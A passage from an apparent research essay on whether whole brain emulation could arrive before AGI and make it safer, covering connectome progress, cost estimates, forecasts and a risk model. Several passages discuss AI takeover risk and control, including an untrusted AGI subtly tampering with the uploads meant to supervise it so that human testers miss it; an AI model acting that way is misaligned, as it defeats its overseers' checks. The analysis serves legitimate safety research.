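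However, she would forget everything she had learned since her state was saved. At a thousandfold speed-up, a subjective year takes less than nine hours, so keeping each researcher within a subjective year of her saved state would mean restoring her about three times a day. The team in the earlier example had 200 subjective years in which each step could build on the last. With yearly restoration, the same work would pass through 200 successive groups of newcomers, each starting with its predecessors' notes.

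Bostrom suggests a way to keep some of the benefit without always erasing what an upload has learned. Before changing herself, she could make a copy and authorize it to reverse the changes within a set period if it thought they had made her worse. But if the changes had made her much cleverer, the copy might not understand her reasons, or she might persuade it to approve them.

### Who controls the restoring

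The same technique would let a tyrant keep his supporters loyal forever. Salamon jokes that Big Brother could use it to keep people's goals fixed. Shulman writes that billions of copies of one saved upload could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the other residents. The copies could enforce a liberal constitution just as well as a permanent dictatorship.

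A dictator with saved copies of uploads could secure loyalty more reliably than any dictator before him. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that cult brainwashing is generally ineffective, that most cult members eventually leave, and that even ruthless governments meet widespread resistance when they try to remake people's values. A dictator with uploads would not have to convert anybody. He could copy one devoted officer a million times and restart each copy before it began to have doubts.

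If an upload can be restored from earlier saved copies, it matters a great deal who decides when to restore her and to which version. An upload whose values had changed might not want her old ones back. Her employer would be tempted to choose the version that earned the most. A laboratory could keep her obedient by restoring her whenever she disagreed with its director, and describe this as keeping her values stable.

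One answer is to divide control among parties that don't trust one another. Shulman proposes something similar for enforcing treaties between states run by rival superorganisms. Each state would contribute copies to a joint inspection team, which would run inside a program whose code everyone could examine. Any member could raise the alarm. Messages to the outside would be short and public so that nobody could hide codes in them, and the inspectors would be regularly restored to an earlier version so that they couldn't take secrets home.

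A laboratory could adapt this by storing the engineer's first-day copy in several countries and requiring their agreement before anyone restored her or changed the stored version. The arrangement would fail if the countries conspired or if one of them seized all the computers. It would have to be in place before the uploads started running fast, because biological negotiators could not keep up afterwards.

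### Growth and loss

Perfectly stable values would not be desirable even if honest people controlled the uploads. If people in 1700 had been able to upload their officials, many countries might still have judges who approved of slavery. Bostrom says that reliably preventing unwanted kinds of people from arising might require banning personal experimentation and social change, and he finds such a fossilised world undesirable in itself.

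We cannot judge whether uploads have changed for the better just by asking them, because selection and editing could produce people who approve of anything. Hanson thinks that if uploads choose to make many poor copies instead of remaining one rich person, this is not bad from their point of view, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. Bostrom would still consider a world of constant drudgery terribly impoverished, even if the workers were conscious. Asking only the people who came before the change is no better, since people asked in 1700 would have rejected the abolition of slavery.

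A better test is whether the later person could persuade the earlier one by giving reasons. Suppose the engineer reads about factory farming and stops eating meat. She could explain her reasons to her saved copy, who might agree after a few subjective months of thought. If her employer had edited her to dislike holidays, she would have no reasons to give the copy. The test is imperfect, since a much cleverer upload might persuade her old self of something false, and some good changes come from experience that is hard to put into words. But it would catch many of the changes that competition is likely to cause.

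Hardly anyone alive today would choose Bostrom's economy without consciousness, where nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth. Uploads could still end up there through a series of purchases that each seemed sensible at the time, so this scenario is the strongest case for limiting what uploads can give up.

People who stayed biological would also need protection from changes that uploads endorsed. A group of uploads might conclude, after honest discussion with their saved copies, that computers would make better use of the land than cities do. Above all, biological people need uploads to remain willing to leave them safe and well off, whatever happens to the rest of human culture. Researchers could test for this willingness more easily than for human values in general, but a labour market would do little to preserve it unless the law made it profitable.

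## Whether emulation can arrive before AGI

Uploads could supervise AGI, replace it or work out how to make it safe only if they existed early enough. Nobody has yet emulated a worm, while AI systems already do a good deal of human intellectual work.

### What researchers have mapped and run

The adult fruit fly's brain was the largest with a complete connectome as of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The FlyWire Consortium had published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, in October 2024. Another team had since mapped a male's brain and nerve cord. Several groups had imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish but were still tracing its neurons.

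Researchers have mapped only small pieces of larger brains. The biggest mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. A similar piece of human cortex makes up 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and researchers fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

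The fly's connectome already runs as a simple computer model. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how a group at the University of California, Berkeley, combined the fly's exact wiring with a rule that makes each digital neuron fire based on the sum of its inputs. When the group stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced parts of feeding and grooming, but it left out differences in cell shape and most of the brain's chemistry.

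In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and was not a copy of any particular person's brain. The team had no human connectome, so it guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. It also gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has.

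### The simulated fly

In 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, beside a display of its flickering brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company said the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

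*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that Eon joined the Berkeley brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons. It then ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds and read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The program turned this activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom", and NeuroMechFly's own controllers, which could already produce walking, moved the legs. Eon did not simulate any of the about 15,000 nerve cord neurons that do this work in a living fly.

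The essay argues that the video would have looked much the same if a short script had replaced the connectome and told the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, warns that a pre-programmed body can hide the failures of a brain model. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

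Eon was more careful in its blog post than in its announcement. It described the visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative" and said the work did not prove that structure alone could recover a fly's whole behaviour. Andregg later told The Verge that uploading comes in degrees. Connecting a brain model to a body is useful engineering, but almost any signal that triggered the controllers at the right moment would have made the simulated fly look convincing. A stronger test would be whether the model could learn, and whether it behaved like a real fly in situations its builders had not prepared for.

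### What a connectome leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986 and have mapped about ten more worms since, but the best models still reproduce only basic behaviours. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann were already asking in 2013 what researchers would need besides the wiring.

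To emulate a brain, researchers would need to know the strength of each synapse. A synapse's size gives some idea of its strength, but *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, says the relation varies a great deal and is unknown for most types of brain cell. Electron microscopes also miss most of the receptors and ion channels that determine how a neuron responds to a signal, as well as the chemicals that change the activity of whole regions at once.

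Recordings of living brains could fill in some of this, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons and 80 per cent of the larval zebrafish's, usually too slowly to detect individual signals.

A connectome also shows a brain at one moment, without the rules by which experience changes it. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading*, describes animals learning to avoid a food that makes them ill several hours later. Some of the neurons involved seem to keep a chemical trace of a new taste for up to eight hours. A researcher who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of the data.

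Without these rules, an upload might be unable to learn. The researcher known as davidad has proposed a crash programme to upload humans. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), which discusses his plan, he says that uploads made by any method he knows would probably be unable to form memories. An uploaded engineer with this limitation could perhaps still review a short plan, but she could not spend 200 subjective years building on her own results, as the head-start plan requires.

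*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its connections and their strengths, but there was no consensus on which physical features a scan would have to capture. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that a perfectly preserved brain would in theory contain enough information for an emulation with the original's memories. This rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded from the same animal's brain cells before preservation.

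An imperfect copy of a brain might be good enough. One reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off numbers, and expects large brains to be just as robust. Another replies that a brain can average out random errors but not an error that affects every cell in the same way, and that a tiny amount of LSD can change how a whole brain behaves. The reply is more worrying for safety, because an upload with such a fault might still work well enough for a laboratory to rely on her.

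### What a map would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. According to Asimov Press, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Software would trace the neurons, but having people correct its mistakes would cost $7–21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

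Asimov Press now thinks that five years and about $100 million would be enough, thanks to three advances. Researchers can soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its normal size, so that cheaper light microscopes can show its connections. They can also make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. Coloured antibodies make the barcode visible, so that software can tell which fragments belong to the same cell. Finally, Google has released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that does much of the checking.

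The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,230 times as many as a mouse brain. The table multiplies each mouse estimate by 1,230. It also includes the recent cost of mapping larval zebrafish, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at roughly $100 a neuron.

| Basis of the estimate | Mouse connectome | Human connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust (2023) | $7.2–21.3 billion | $9–26 trillion |
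| Recent zebrafish projects | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Asimov Press | $100 million | $120 billion |

The Asimov Press estimate is about $1.40 per neuron, a seventieth of the zebrafish cost, and nobody has yet mapped a whole brain that cheaply. Human neurons are also spread through more tissue than a mouse's, so scaling by volume instead of neuron count would roughly double the human figures. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* scales the Wellcome numbers by volume and gets $20–59 trillion. At the other extreme, according to the same review, a human connectome for less than $1 billion could be within reach in under ten years if barcodes removed the need for human checking and several other techniques worked as hoped.

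Mapping a human brain in five years would require about 1,230 times as much equipment as the mouse project. With the same equipment, it would take more than 6,000 years. All these prices cover the wiring but not most of the work on how neurons respond and learn.

### Forecasts for emulation and AGI

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) was an early attempt to forecast when emulation will arrive. The model draws random values for the uncertain quantities, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates. It gave a 50 per cent chance of human emulation before 2059, assuming it ever arrives, and only a 10 per cent chance before 2040. Hanson, who quotes these figures in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, objected that in the model, the cost of computing stops falling for good by about 2040.

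The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were much less optimistic. Their median dates were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans, with a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075. They had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so the human date is very rough. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part.

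Forecasts for AGI are mostly earlier than those for emulation. In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median forecast of 2050 among its experts, who used a demanding definition of AGI and assumed that it would arrive before 2100.

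| Forecast | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AGI | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050 |
| Sandberg | Human emulation | 2059 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Human emulation | 2125 |

Forecasts place emulation between nine and 93 years after AGI, depending on which ones are compared. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems with subjective experience, and 89 per cent thought such systems unlikely to arrive before AGI. The experts judged that the first would most likely come from machine learning. If uploads would be conscious, those 89 per cent must also think uploads unlikely to arrive before AGI.

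Measured progress also suggests that emulation will not arrive before AGI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The cost of mapping a neuron halved roughly every five years, from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish. These trends measure different things, and the cost of mapping may now be falling faster than that, but progress towards emulation would have to accelerate sharply to catch up.

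A modest slowdown in AI would not be enough for emulation to arrive first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. If calls like his delayed AGI by two years, it would arrive in 2034 on the Metaculus forecast, still 25 years before Sandberg's median date for emulation. The decades-long pause that Wei Dai favours might be long enough.

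AI progress could also slow down on its own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that emulation and deep learning have different bottlenecks, so a slowdown in one would not necessarily affect the other equally. If today's AI methods stopped short of AGI and brain mapping kept getting cheaper, emulation might still come first.

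### Copying a brain or building a mind

Yudkowsky's comparison between enlarging a living bird and building a Boeing 747 also suggests that AGI may arrive before emulation. Engineers built aircraft without feathers or muscles, and AI developers may similarly find a way to general intelligence that is much simpler than a brain.

But an emulation only has to copy the bird at its original size, and copying can be easier than understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on this when they argue that builders need to know only how each part of the brain responds locally. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives the example of a laptop that imitates an old Nintendo console. Once the program reproduces the hardware correctly, the console's games run as they always did, even if the programmer knows nothing about them.

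The programmer does need to know exactly how the hardware works, though, and neuroscientists don't know this about the brain. Byrnes argues that the brain's low-level parts may be so varied and strange that copying it without understanding it is the harder route. His best example is the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in pulses while a mother suckles her young, which makes her milk flow. The pulses can be described in one sentence, but reproducing them from the properties of individual cells apparently took decades, even though the researchers could reach those cells unusually easily and knew exactly what result they wanted. Someone copying a whole brain would often not know what a circuit was supposed to do, and so could not tell when the model was wrong.

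If Byrnes is right, whoever builds an upload will also understand much about how brains produce intelligence, and others could use that knowledge to build AGI. He expects any period with uploads but without brain-like AGI to last a couple of years at most. Two years would still be valuable to a team of uploads running a thousand times faster than humans, if enough computing power were available.

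The record so far favours Yudkowsky's view. AI has advanced enormously without copying anyone's brain, while nobody has finished emulating the worm 40 years after its connectome was published. But brain emulation has had far fewer resources than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, so its slow progress is weak evidence about what a large programme could do.

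### A crash programme

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that workshop participants rated emulation as potentially the most impactful neuroscience approach to AI safety, but also the least feasible. Davidad has proposed trying to make it feasible with a great deal of money. In 2023 he called his proposal the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "maybe even faster, given unlimited funding".

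Davidad's plan starts from the argument that a scan would have to capture the brain's cell membranes and synapses but could ignore most of what is inside the cells. People can react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can spread only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical, and electrical signals in the brain depend on voltages across cell membranes. The scan would also have to measure the proteins in the membranes, because these determine how a neuron responds. Davidad thought it about 70 per cent likely that these proteins would be a serious obstacle, since nobody has a way to label enough kinds of them at once.

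He also worked out what the microscopes would cost. The human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which becomes 1.9 cubic metres when the tissue is expanded elevenfold in each direction. One microscope can scan about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so scanning all the tissue would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

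Mass production could make the microscopes much cheaper. If the unit price fell by 20 per cent each time the total number doubled, the last ones would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. X-rays from particle accelerators might do the same job with about $3 billion of equipment. But X-rays can't distinguish many kinds of protein, so that method would work only if researchers could infer the proteins from the shapes of the cells.

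According to the discussion of his plan, the whole programme would take about 15 years and cost about $500 billion. If it began in 2027 and kept to schedule, it would finish in 2042, eight years before the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI but ten years after Metaculus's. The plan is a reasonable bet only for someone who expects AGI to take a long time or believes governments can delay it.

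Critics doubt the schedule is realistic. One commenter objects that the argument from reaction times covers only quick thoughts, whereas research takes hours or months and depends on slower changes in the brain. Another would finish emulating the worm first, to learn which details can safely be omitted. A participant fears that researchers would keep adjusting their models to fit the data without noticing that a whole mechanism was missing. Others question what the uploads would achieve, since a century of work by researchers no cleverer than today's might end with a plausible plan that fails. Even davidad no longer pursues uploading, partly because he doesn't think it would save the world.

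### Help from AI

The same progress that brings AGI closer also speeds up brain mapping. Davidad says AI began to speed up neuron tracing substantially in 2017. He expects it to help next with modelling how a mapped nervous system behaves, and then with controlling microscopes to collect more information from each scan. Designing the microscopes would be harder to automate, and managing the factories that make and repair them would be hardest. He thinks this last step requires abilities close to a superintelligence's, one that could maintain a fleet of robots by itself.

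The steps that AI can't speed up would limit how soon emulation could arrive. If half of a 20-year programme consisted of building equipment and running experiments on living tissue, an AI that did everything else instantly would still leave ten years of work. An AI that could also run the factories and the experiments would probably be AGI already.

One possible shortcut is to skip most of the biology. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests filling a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, then training a neural network to make a virtual mouse behave exactly like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. Progress in AI would directly help this plan because it depends on machine learning. But, like the chatbot trained on a diary, the result might imitate the animal without working the same way.

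AGI might instead come first and build emulation itself. One of Byrnes's commenters thinks this makes present research pointless, because AGI will invent anything harder to build than AGI. Byrnes agrees that there would be little reason to work on emulation now if there were no danger of AGI killing everyone.

The order matters because of that danger. As with Moravec's robot surgeon, developers who could trust an AGI to create the uploads would hardly need them for protection. If they couldn't trust it, they would be asking it to build its own supervisors. It could make the uploads slightly more obedient or less suspicious, and human testers would find the change very hard to detect.

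Between those two cases, developers might have an early AGI that they could control but would not trust with much. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo, compares the arrival of emulation with that of superintelligence, which leaves room for uploads that come after the first AGI but before much more powerful systems. The controlled AGI could design microscopes and analyse scans while people checked each step. The uploads could then help make its successors safe. For this to work, AI progress would have to pause at this stage for as long as it took to build the equipment, scan the volunteers and test the results.

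## Whether pursuing emulation lowers or raises the total risk

Someone could hope that emulation arrives before AGI and still oppose funding it, even if a government could finish it in time. It might be safer for uploads to arrive first, but a programme that stopped partway might produce no uploads and still teach AI developers a great deal about how brains produce intelligence.

Many of the first researchers to study the question reached a similar position. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. In 2010, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the risks of AI, agreed that it would probably be better for emulation to come first, but thought further analysis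 could easily overturn this conclusion. They were much less sure that speeding up emulation was the best way to reduce the risk.

Participants in a 2011 workshop put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 per cent if de novo AI came first, but their best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate emulation. Their main reason was that doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare. According to the workshop's report, which is quoted in the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, the way these opinions were gathered had many shortcomings.

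### Three possible advantages

Bostrom considers three reasons to think emulation would be safer than AI, and *Superintelligence 27* lists his doubts about each. One reason is that people have long experience of what human minds can do, so they should understand an upload's abilities better than an AGI's, at least until technicians modify the upload. Another is that an upload would inherit human motives, though this helps only if the copy is accurate and the original can be trusted with power.

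The third possible advantage is a slower takeoff, the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. AGI could take off quickly if there were a hardware overhang, meaning the world already had many more computers than the first AGI needed. An emulation uses computing power less efficiently than AGI would, so the overhang would be smaller. If each upload needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, developers would have to build many more computers before uploads became numerous, but they might not have to if each needed only 10¹⁵.

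*Superintelligence 27* raises the possibility that emulation would advance abruptly rather than gradually. An almost finished emulation of an accountant might be useless, while a finished one could do the accounts on its first day. Uploads might also set off a takeoff by modifying themselves. At a Carboncopies workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations concerned with existential risk, asked what would happen if uploads could gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity.

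A slow takeoff gives people more time to correct mistakes, but it also makes it more likely that many competing groups will hold power, with nobody able to restrain them all. Selection would then have longer to change the uploads' values.

### The second transition

Uploads would not remove the danger from AGI, because somebody could still build it. Humanity would have to survive the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of more powerful AGI, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the second transition. If AGI came first and turned out to be safe, there might be only one dangerous transition, since a mature AGI would be able to manage whatever risks emulation brought.

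The second transition might be less dangerous than AGI would have been without uploads. Fast and numerous uploads would narrow the gap between AGI and the people trying to control it, although Bostrom puts little weight on this because the gap could still be wide. He puts more weight on the head start that Salamon and Shulman describe. In his example, a developer six months ahead of its rivals runs patient, safety-minded uploads at 100,000 times normal speed, which gives them 50,000 subjective years to work on AGI safety.

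Fast uploads might also build a different kind of AGI. Salamon points out that they would have much more time to think per unit of computing power. Biological researchers with a large computer may find it easiest to try millions of designs and keep whatever works. Trials would feel much slower to fast uploads, so they would have a strong reason to work out beforehand why a design should succeed.

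AGI developers could use uploads too. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that emulation would give both sides more time, so it would favour safety researchers only if they controlled most of the uploads. Another replies that a group dominating emulation would have no strong reason to rush towards AGI, since it would already have most of the power AGI could bring. That seems right for a single dominant group, but several companies with their own uploads would still race one another.

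Bostrom concludes that uploads would probably make the arrival of AGI safer. Once he adds the risk from the uploads themselves, he can't tell whether it would be better for emulation or AGI to come first. He thinks putting emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans' ability to manage AGI.

### Eth's comparison of the three routes

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that developing emulation first is better despite the second transition. He expects AGI to be a much bigger risk than uploads, so he mainly asks how uploads would affect its arrival. The designers of a de novo AGI would have to express values such as fairness in a form a machine could follow, which he considers an enormous task. Uploads would start with human values and could think about the problem much faster. If a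 highly competent team of them still couldn't solve it, biological researchers would be even less likely to. Eth adds that while an AGI was learning human values, uploads could judge its behaviour much faster than biological people could.

He is less convincing on the danger from the uploads themselves. He thinks they would be unlikely to take over at first because the world already had seven billion human-level minds and none had taken over. But none of those people could think a thousand times faster than everyone else or staff an army with copies of themselves. His other reason, that brains are hard to improve quickly, is more convincing.

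Eth also considers the economy of uploads that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*. Hanson expects typical uploads to be more patient, less prone to mistakes and more law-abiding than most people today, which would help them avoid building an unsafe AGI. But their economy would also be more competitive than ours, so firms might consider safety precautions too expensive.

Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AGI would be the most dangerous kind.

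| Route to AGI | Main technologies needed | Eth's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | AI research and computing power | Has no human values to begin with, but is the least messy and so the easiest to align with chosen values |
| Neuromorphic | Neuroscience and computing power | Least safe, because it is messy and lacks human safeguards such as compassion |
| Emulation | Neuroscience, computing power and tiny probes that record inside living brains | Probably safest, because it inherits a particular person's values |

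By these assessments, neuromorphic AGI is less safe than de novo AGI, and emulation is the safest of the three. Safety rises steeply as a brain-like system comes close to being a person. An emulation programme that stalled before that point could leave the world with neuromorphic AGI, the most dangerous option.

### How emulation research could produce other AI

In 2014, Bostrom expected this kind of spillover. He thought efforts to emulate a brain would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a distorted copy of a person. Developers who borrow parts from the brain can succeed without fully understanding what they have built. He compared this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers.

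Emulation research is likely to spill over into AI development because researchers have to model small pieces of the brain, and check that the models work, before they can emulate a whole one. A laboratory able to emulate a whole brain could have emulated a patch of cortex years earlier. The patch would have no conscience or childhood memories, but it might learn in a way that AI developers would find useful.

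Suppose researchers discover the rule neurons follow to store a fact after a single exposure. An uploaded engineer would need this rule to remember her work. An AI company could build it into a language model within months, without emulating the rest of the brain.

AI developers might not have to understand brain data to use it. Artificial networks that recognise images already show activity somewhat like that of the visual cortex. A company could train a network to reproduce recordings from thousands of brains, much as companies now train networks to predict text. The resulting network would not be an emulation of any particular person, so it would lack whatever safety comes from choosing a good person to emulate.

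### The case that emulation research does more harm than good

Some critics conclude that emulation research is harmful by default. They accept that a complete emulation would be dangerous but think it would probably be worth the risk, given the threat from AGI. They object to partial progress, because a programme that solved between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would mostly help AI developers, and a programme that makes real progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. They see a precedent in AI safety research, some of which has sped up AI without showing how to make AGI safe.

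A programme could try to avoid this by leaving out the slow changes in neurons that underlie learning. But the upload could not learn, and the critics think she would be only about as useful as a current language model.

Another approach is to let machine learning fill the gaps in what neuroscientists know. If researchers didn't know how the engineer's neurons changed over a day, they could train a substitute until the whole emulation performed well. But finding a substitute that performs well is much easier than finding one that works the way her neurons did. The emulated engineer might seem normal at first and then become less human as she learned. The researchers would also have shown AI companies how to turn a partial emulation into a more capable machine.

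A single well-guarded project could in principle prevent spillover by publishing nothing until it had a complete human emulation. But it would need many specialists for many years, and the critics doubt that it could keep its methods from leaking. Even if outsiders learned only that a method had worked, they would know what to try.

This is a good argument against assuming that a failed programme would do no harm. It is weaker evidence that the harm would be large, because that would require AI developers to find something in the brain that they couldn't easily invent themselves. The critics acknowledge that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. They attribute this to how little neuroscientists have learned, but it could also be because brains have little to offer AI developers.

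### Choosing which research to fund

Funders could try to support only the parts of emulation research that are least useful for AI. One suggestion is to pay for better brain scanning but not for better models of neurons. The brain's wiring evolved to suit biological neurons, so a map of it may be of little use for building a network from very different artificial neurons. An accurate neuron model could be useful in AI even without a map.

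Emulation needs both, so this policy would only postpone the risky research. That could still help. If scanners and brain maps were ready when researchers learned to model neurons, they might be able to run a human emulation soon afterwards, and AI companies would have less time to use the models first. However, a company could perhaps train its networks to imitate the maps without any neuron model.

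Eth would instead fund nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that record chemical and electrical activity inside a living brain in great detail. He thinks emulation is unlikely to succeed without them because neurons process information inside their branches and synapses, and scans of dead tissue can't record this activity. Sandberg and Bostrom are more optimistic about combining such scans with laboratory experiments on neurons. Eth expects the probes to help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, which could work without many of these details.

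The probes would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with de novo AI. Eth replies that emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together, while de novo AI might arrive at a very different time. Suppose neuromorphic AI is due two years before emulation and ten years after de novo AI. If the probes brought emulation forward by three years relative to neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI forward by three years relative to de novo AI, emulation would arrive a year before neuromorphic AI. But de novo AI would still arrive before both, so the probes would not have made the world any safer.

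Koene and Sandberg doubt that spillover into AI research would be large, whatever funders choose. At the Carboncopies workshop, Koene asked whether emulation research might reveal the insight that makes superintelligent AI possible. According to Wiley, Koene and Sandberg concluded that it wouldn't necessarily, since people could reproduce the low-level behaviour of neurons without working out the brain's algorithms. Wiley sums up the effect on AI research as unclear.

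Koene and Sandberg's view is easier to accept for a finished emulation than for the research leading up to it. Researchers would have to test their models on small pieces of brain, and Byrnes's example of oxytocin neurons suggests that they would often need to know what a piece was for. AI developers could also use a low-level detail such as a rule for how synapses change. Their argument is therefore a reason to think spillover is less likely than the critics fear, but not a reason to ignore it.

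### Spillover now that de novo AI leads

When Bostrom compared the routes, he could still hope that designers would thoroughly understand the first AGI. Developers only partly understand today's large networks, so adding a learning rule from the brain might make little difference to their understanding, and neuromorphic AI may no longer be much more dangerous than de novo AGI. De novo AGI could also arrive before brain research has contributed anything.

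Spillover could still bring AGI sooner. AI companies now have enough engineers and computers to exploit a useful discovery almost at once. Some people are already looking for one, including Flourish, a well-funded company that hopes to find the brain's core algorithm. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, so studying the brain may well show AI developers how to make models learn more efficiently. If inefficient learning were the last obstacle to AGI, removing it could leave safety researchers with years less to prepare.

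The harm would be smaller if companies like Flourish found the important algorithms first. An emulation project would then have few dangerous discoveries left to make and would mainly contribute the other things an upload requires. Some of the critics accept that racing to complete an emulation could make sense in that case.

### Putting the risks together

The dispute comes down to five quantities. Let r be the risk of disaster from AGI in a world without emulation, e the risk from the arrival of uploads, and a the risk from AGI after that. Let s be the chance that emulation research produces neuromorphic AI first, and n the risk of disaster if it does. When there is no spillover, humanity has to get through both transitions, and its chance of doing so is (1 − e)(1 − a). Pursuing emulation therefore lowers the total risk if

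s·n + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − e)(1 − a)] < r.

The numbers in the table are only illustrations. In the first four rows r is 20 per cent, and in the last it is 86 per cent. The 86 per cent figure matches the 2011 workshop's estimate if anything short of a good outcome counts as a disaster.

| Case | r | e | a | s | n | Total risk if people pursue emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0% | – | 14.5% |
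| Likely and dangerous spillover | 20% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20.7% |
| Spillover no worse than other AGI | 20% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Uploads that hardly help with AGI | 20% | 5% | 18% | 0% | – | 22.1% |
| Pessimism about AGI | 86% | 5% | 43% | 40% | 90% | 63.5% |

In the first row, uploads halve the risk from AGI, which more than makes up for the risk they add. Without spillover, they would have to bring the risk from AGI below about 16 per cent to lower the total risk. With the second row's value of n, pursuing emulation raises the total risk once the chance of spillover exceeds about 35 per cent. In the third row, spillover would add no risk even if it were certain, because neuromorphic AI is no more dangerous than the AGI that people would otherwise have built.

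The last row shows why pessimists about AGI might accept a large chance of spillover. The 2011 participants were pessimists but still advised against speeding up emulation, perhaps because they expected less help from uploads than the figures in that row imply. They also worried about lost time, which the formula includes only indirectly, through a higher n or a higher a if emulation research hastened AGI and left people less prepared.

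According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who is pessimistic about controlling AGI and less worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world of many competing powers. It also makes more sense if that person expects emulation and AGI to arrive at about the same time, because otherwise extra funding is unlikely to change which comes first.

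The formula assumes that emulation arrives before AGI or not at all, but most forecasts put it afterwards. Suppose that a programme that avoids spillover still has only a one in ten chance of finishing before AGI, and that the risk from AGI stays at 20 per cent if the programme finishes late. With the first row's figures, the total risk falls from 20 per cent to about 19.5 per cent. With the second row's figures, it rises to 23.7 per cent, because spillover can add risk even if the programme finishes too late to bring any benefit. The programme would then be worth pursuing only if the chance of spillover were below about 5 per cent, unless governments could also delay AGI to give the programme a better chance of finishing first.

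## Who benefits from uploading

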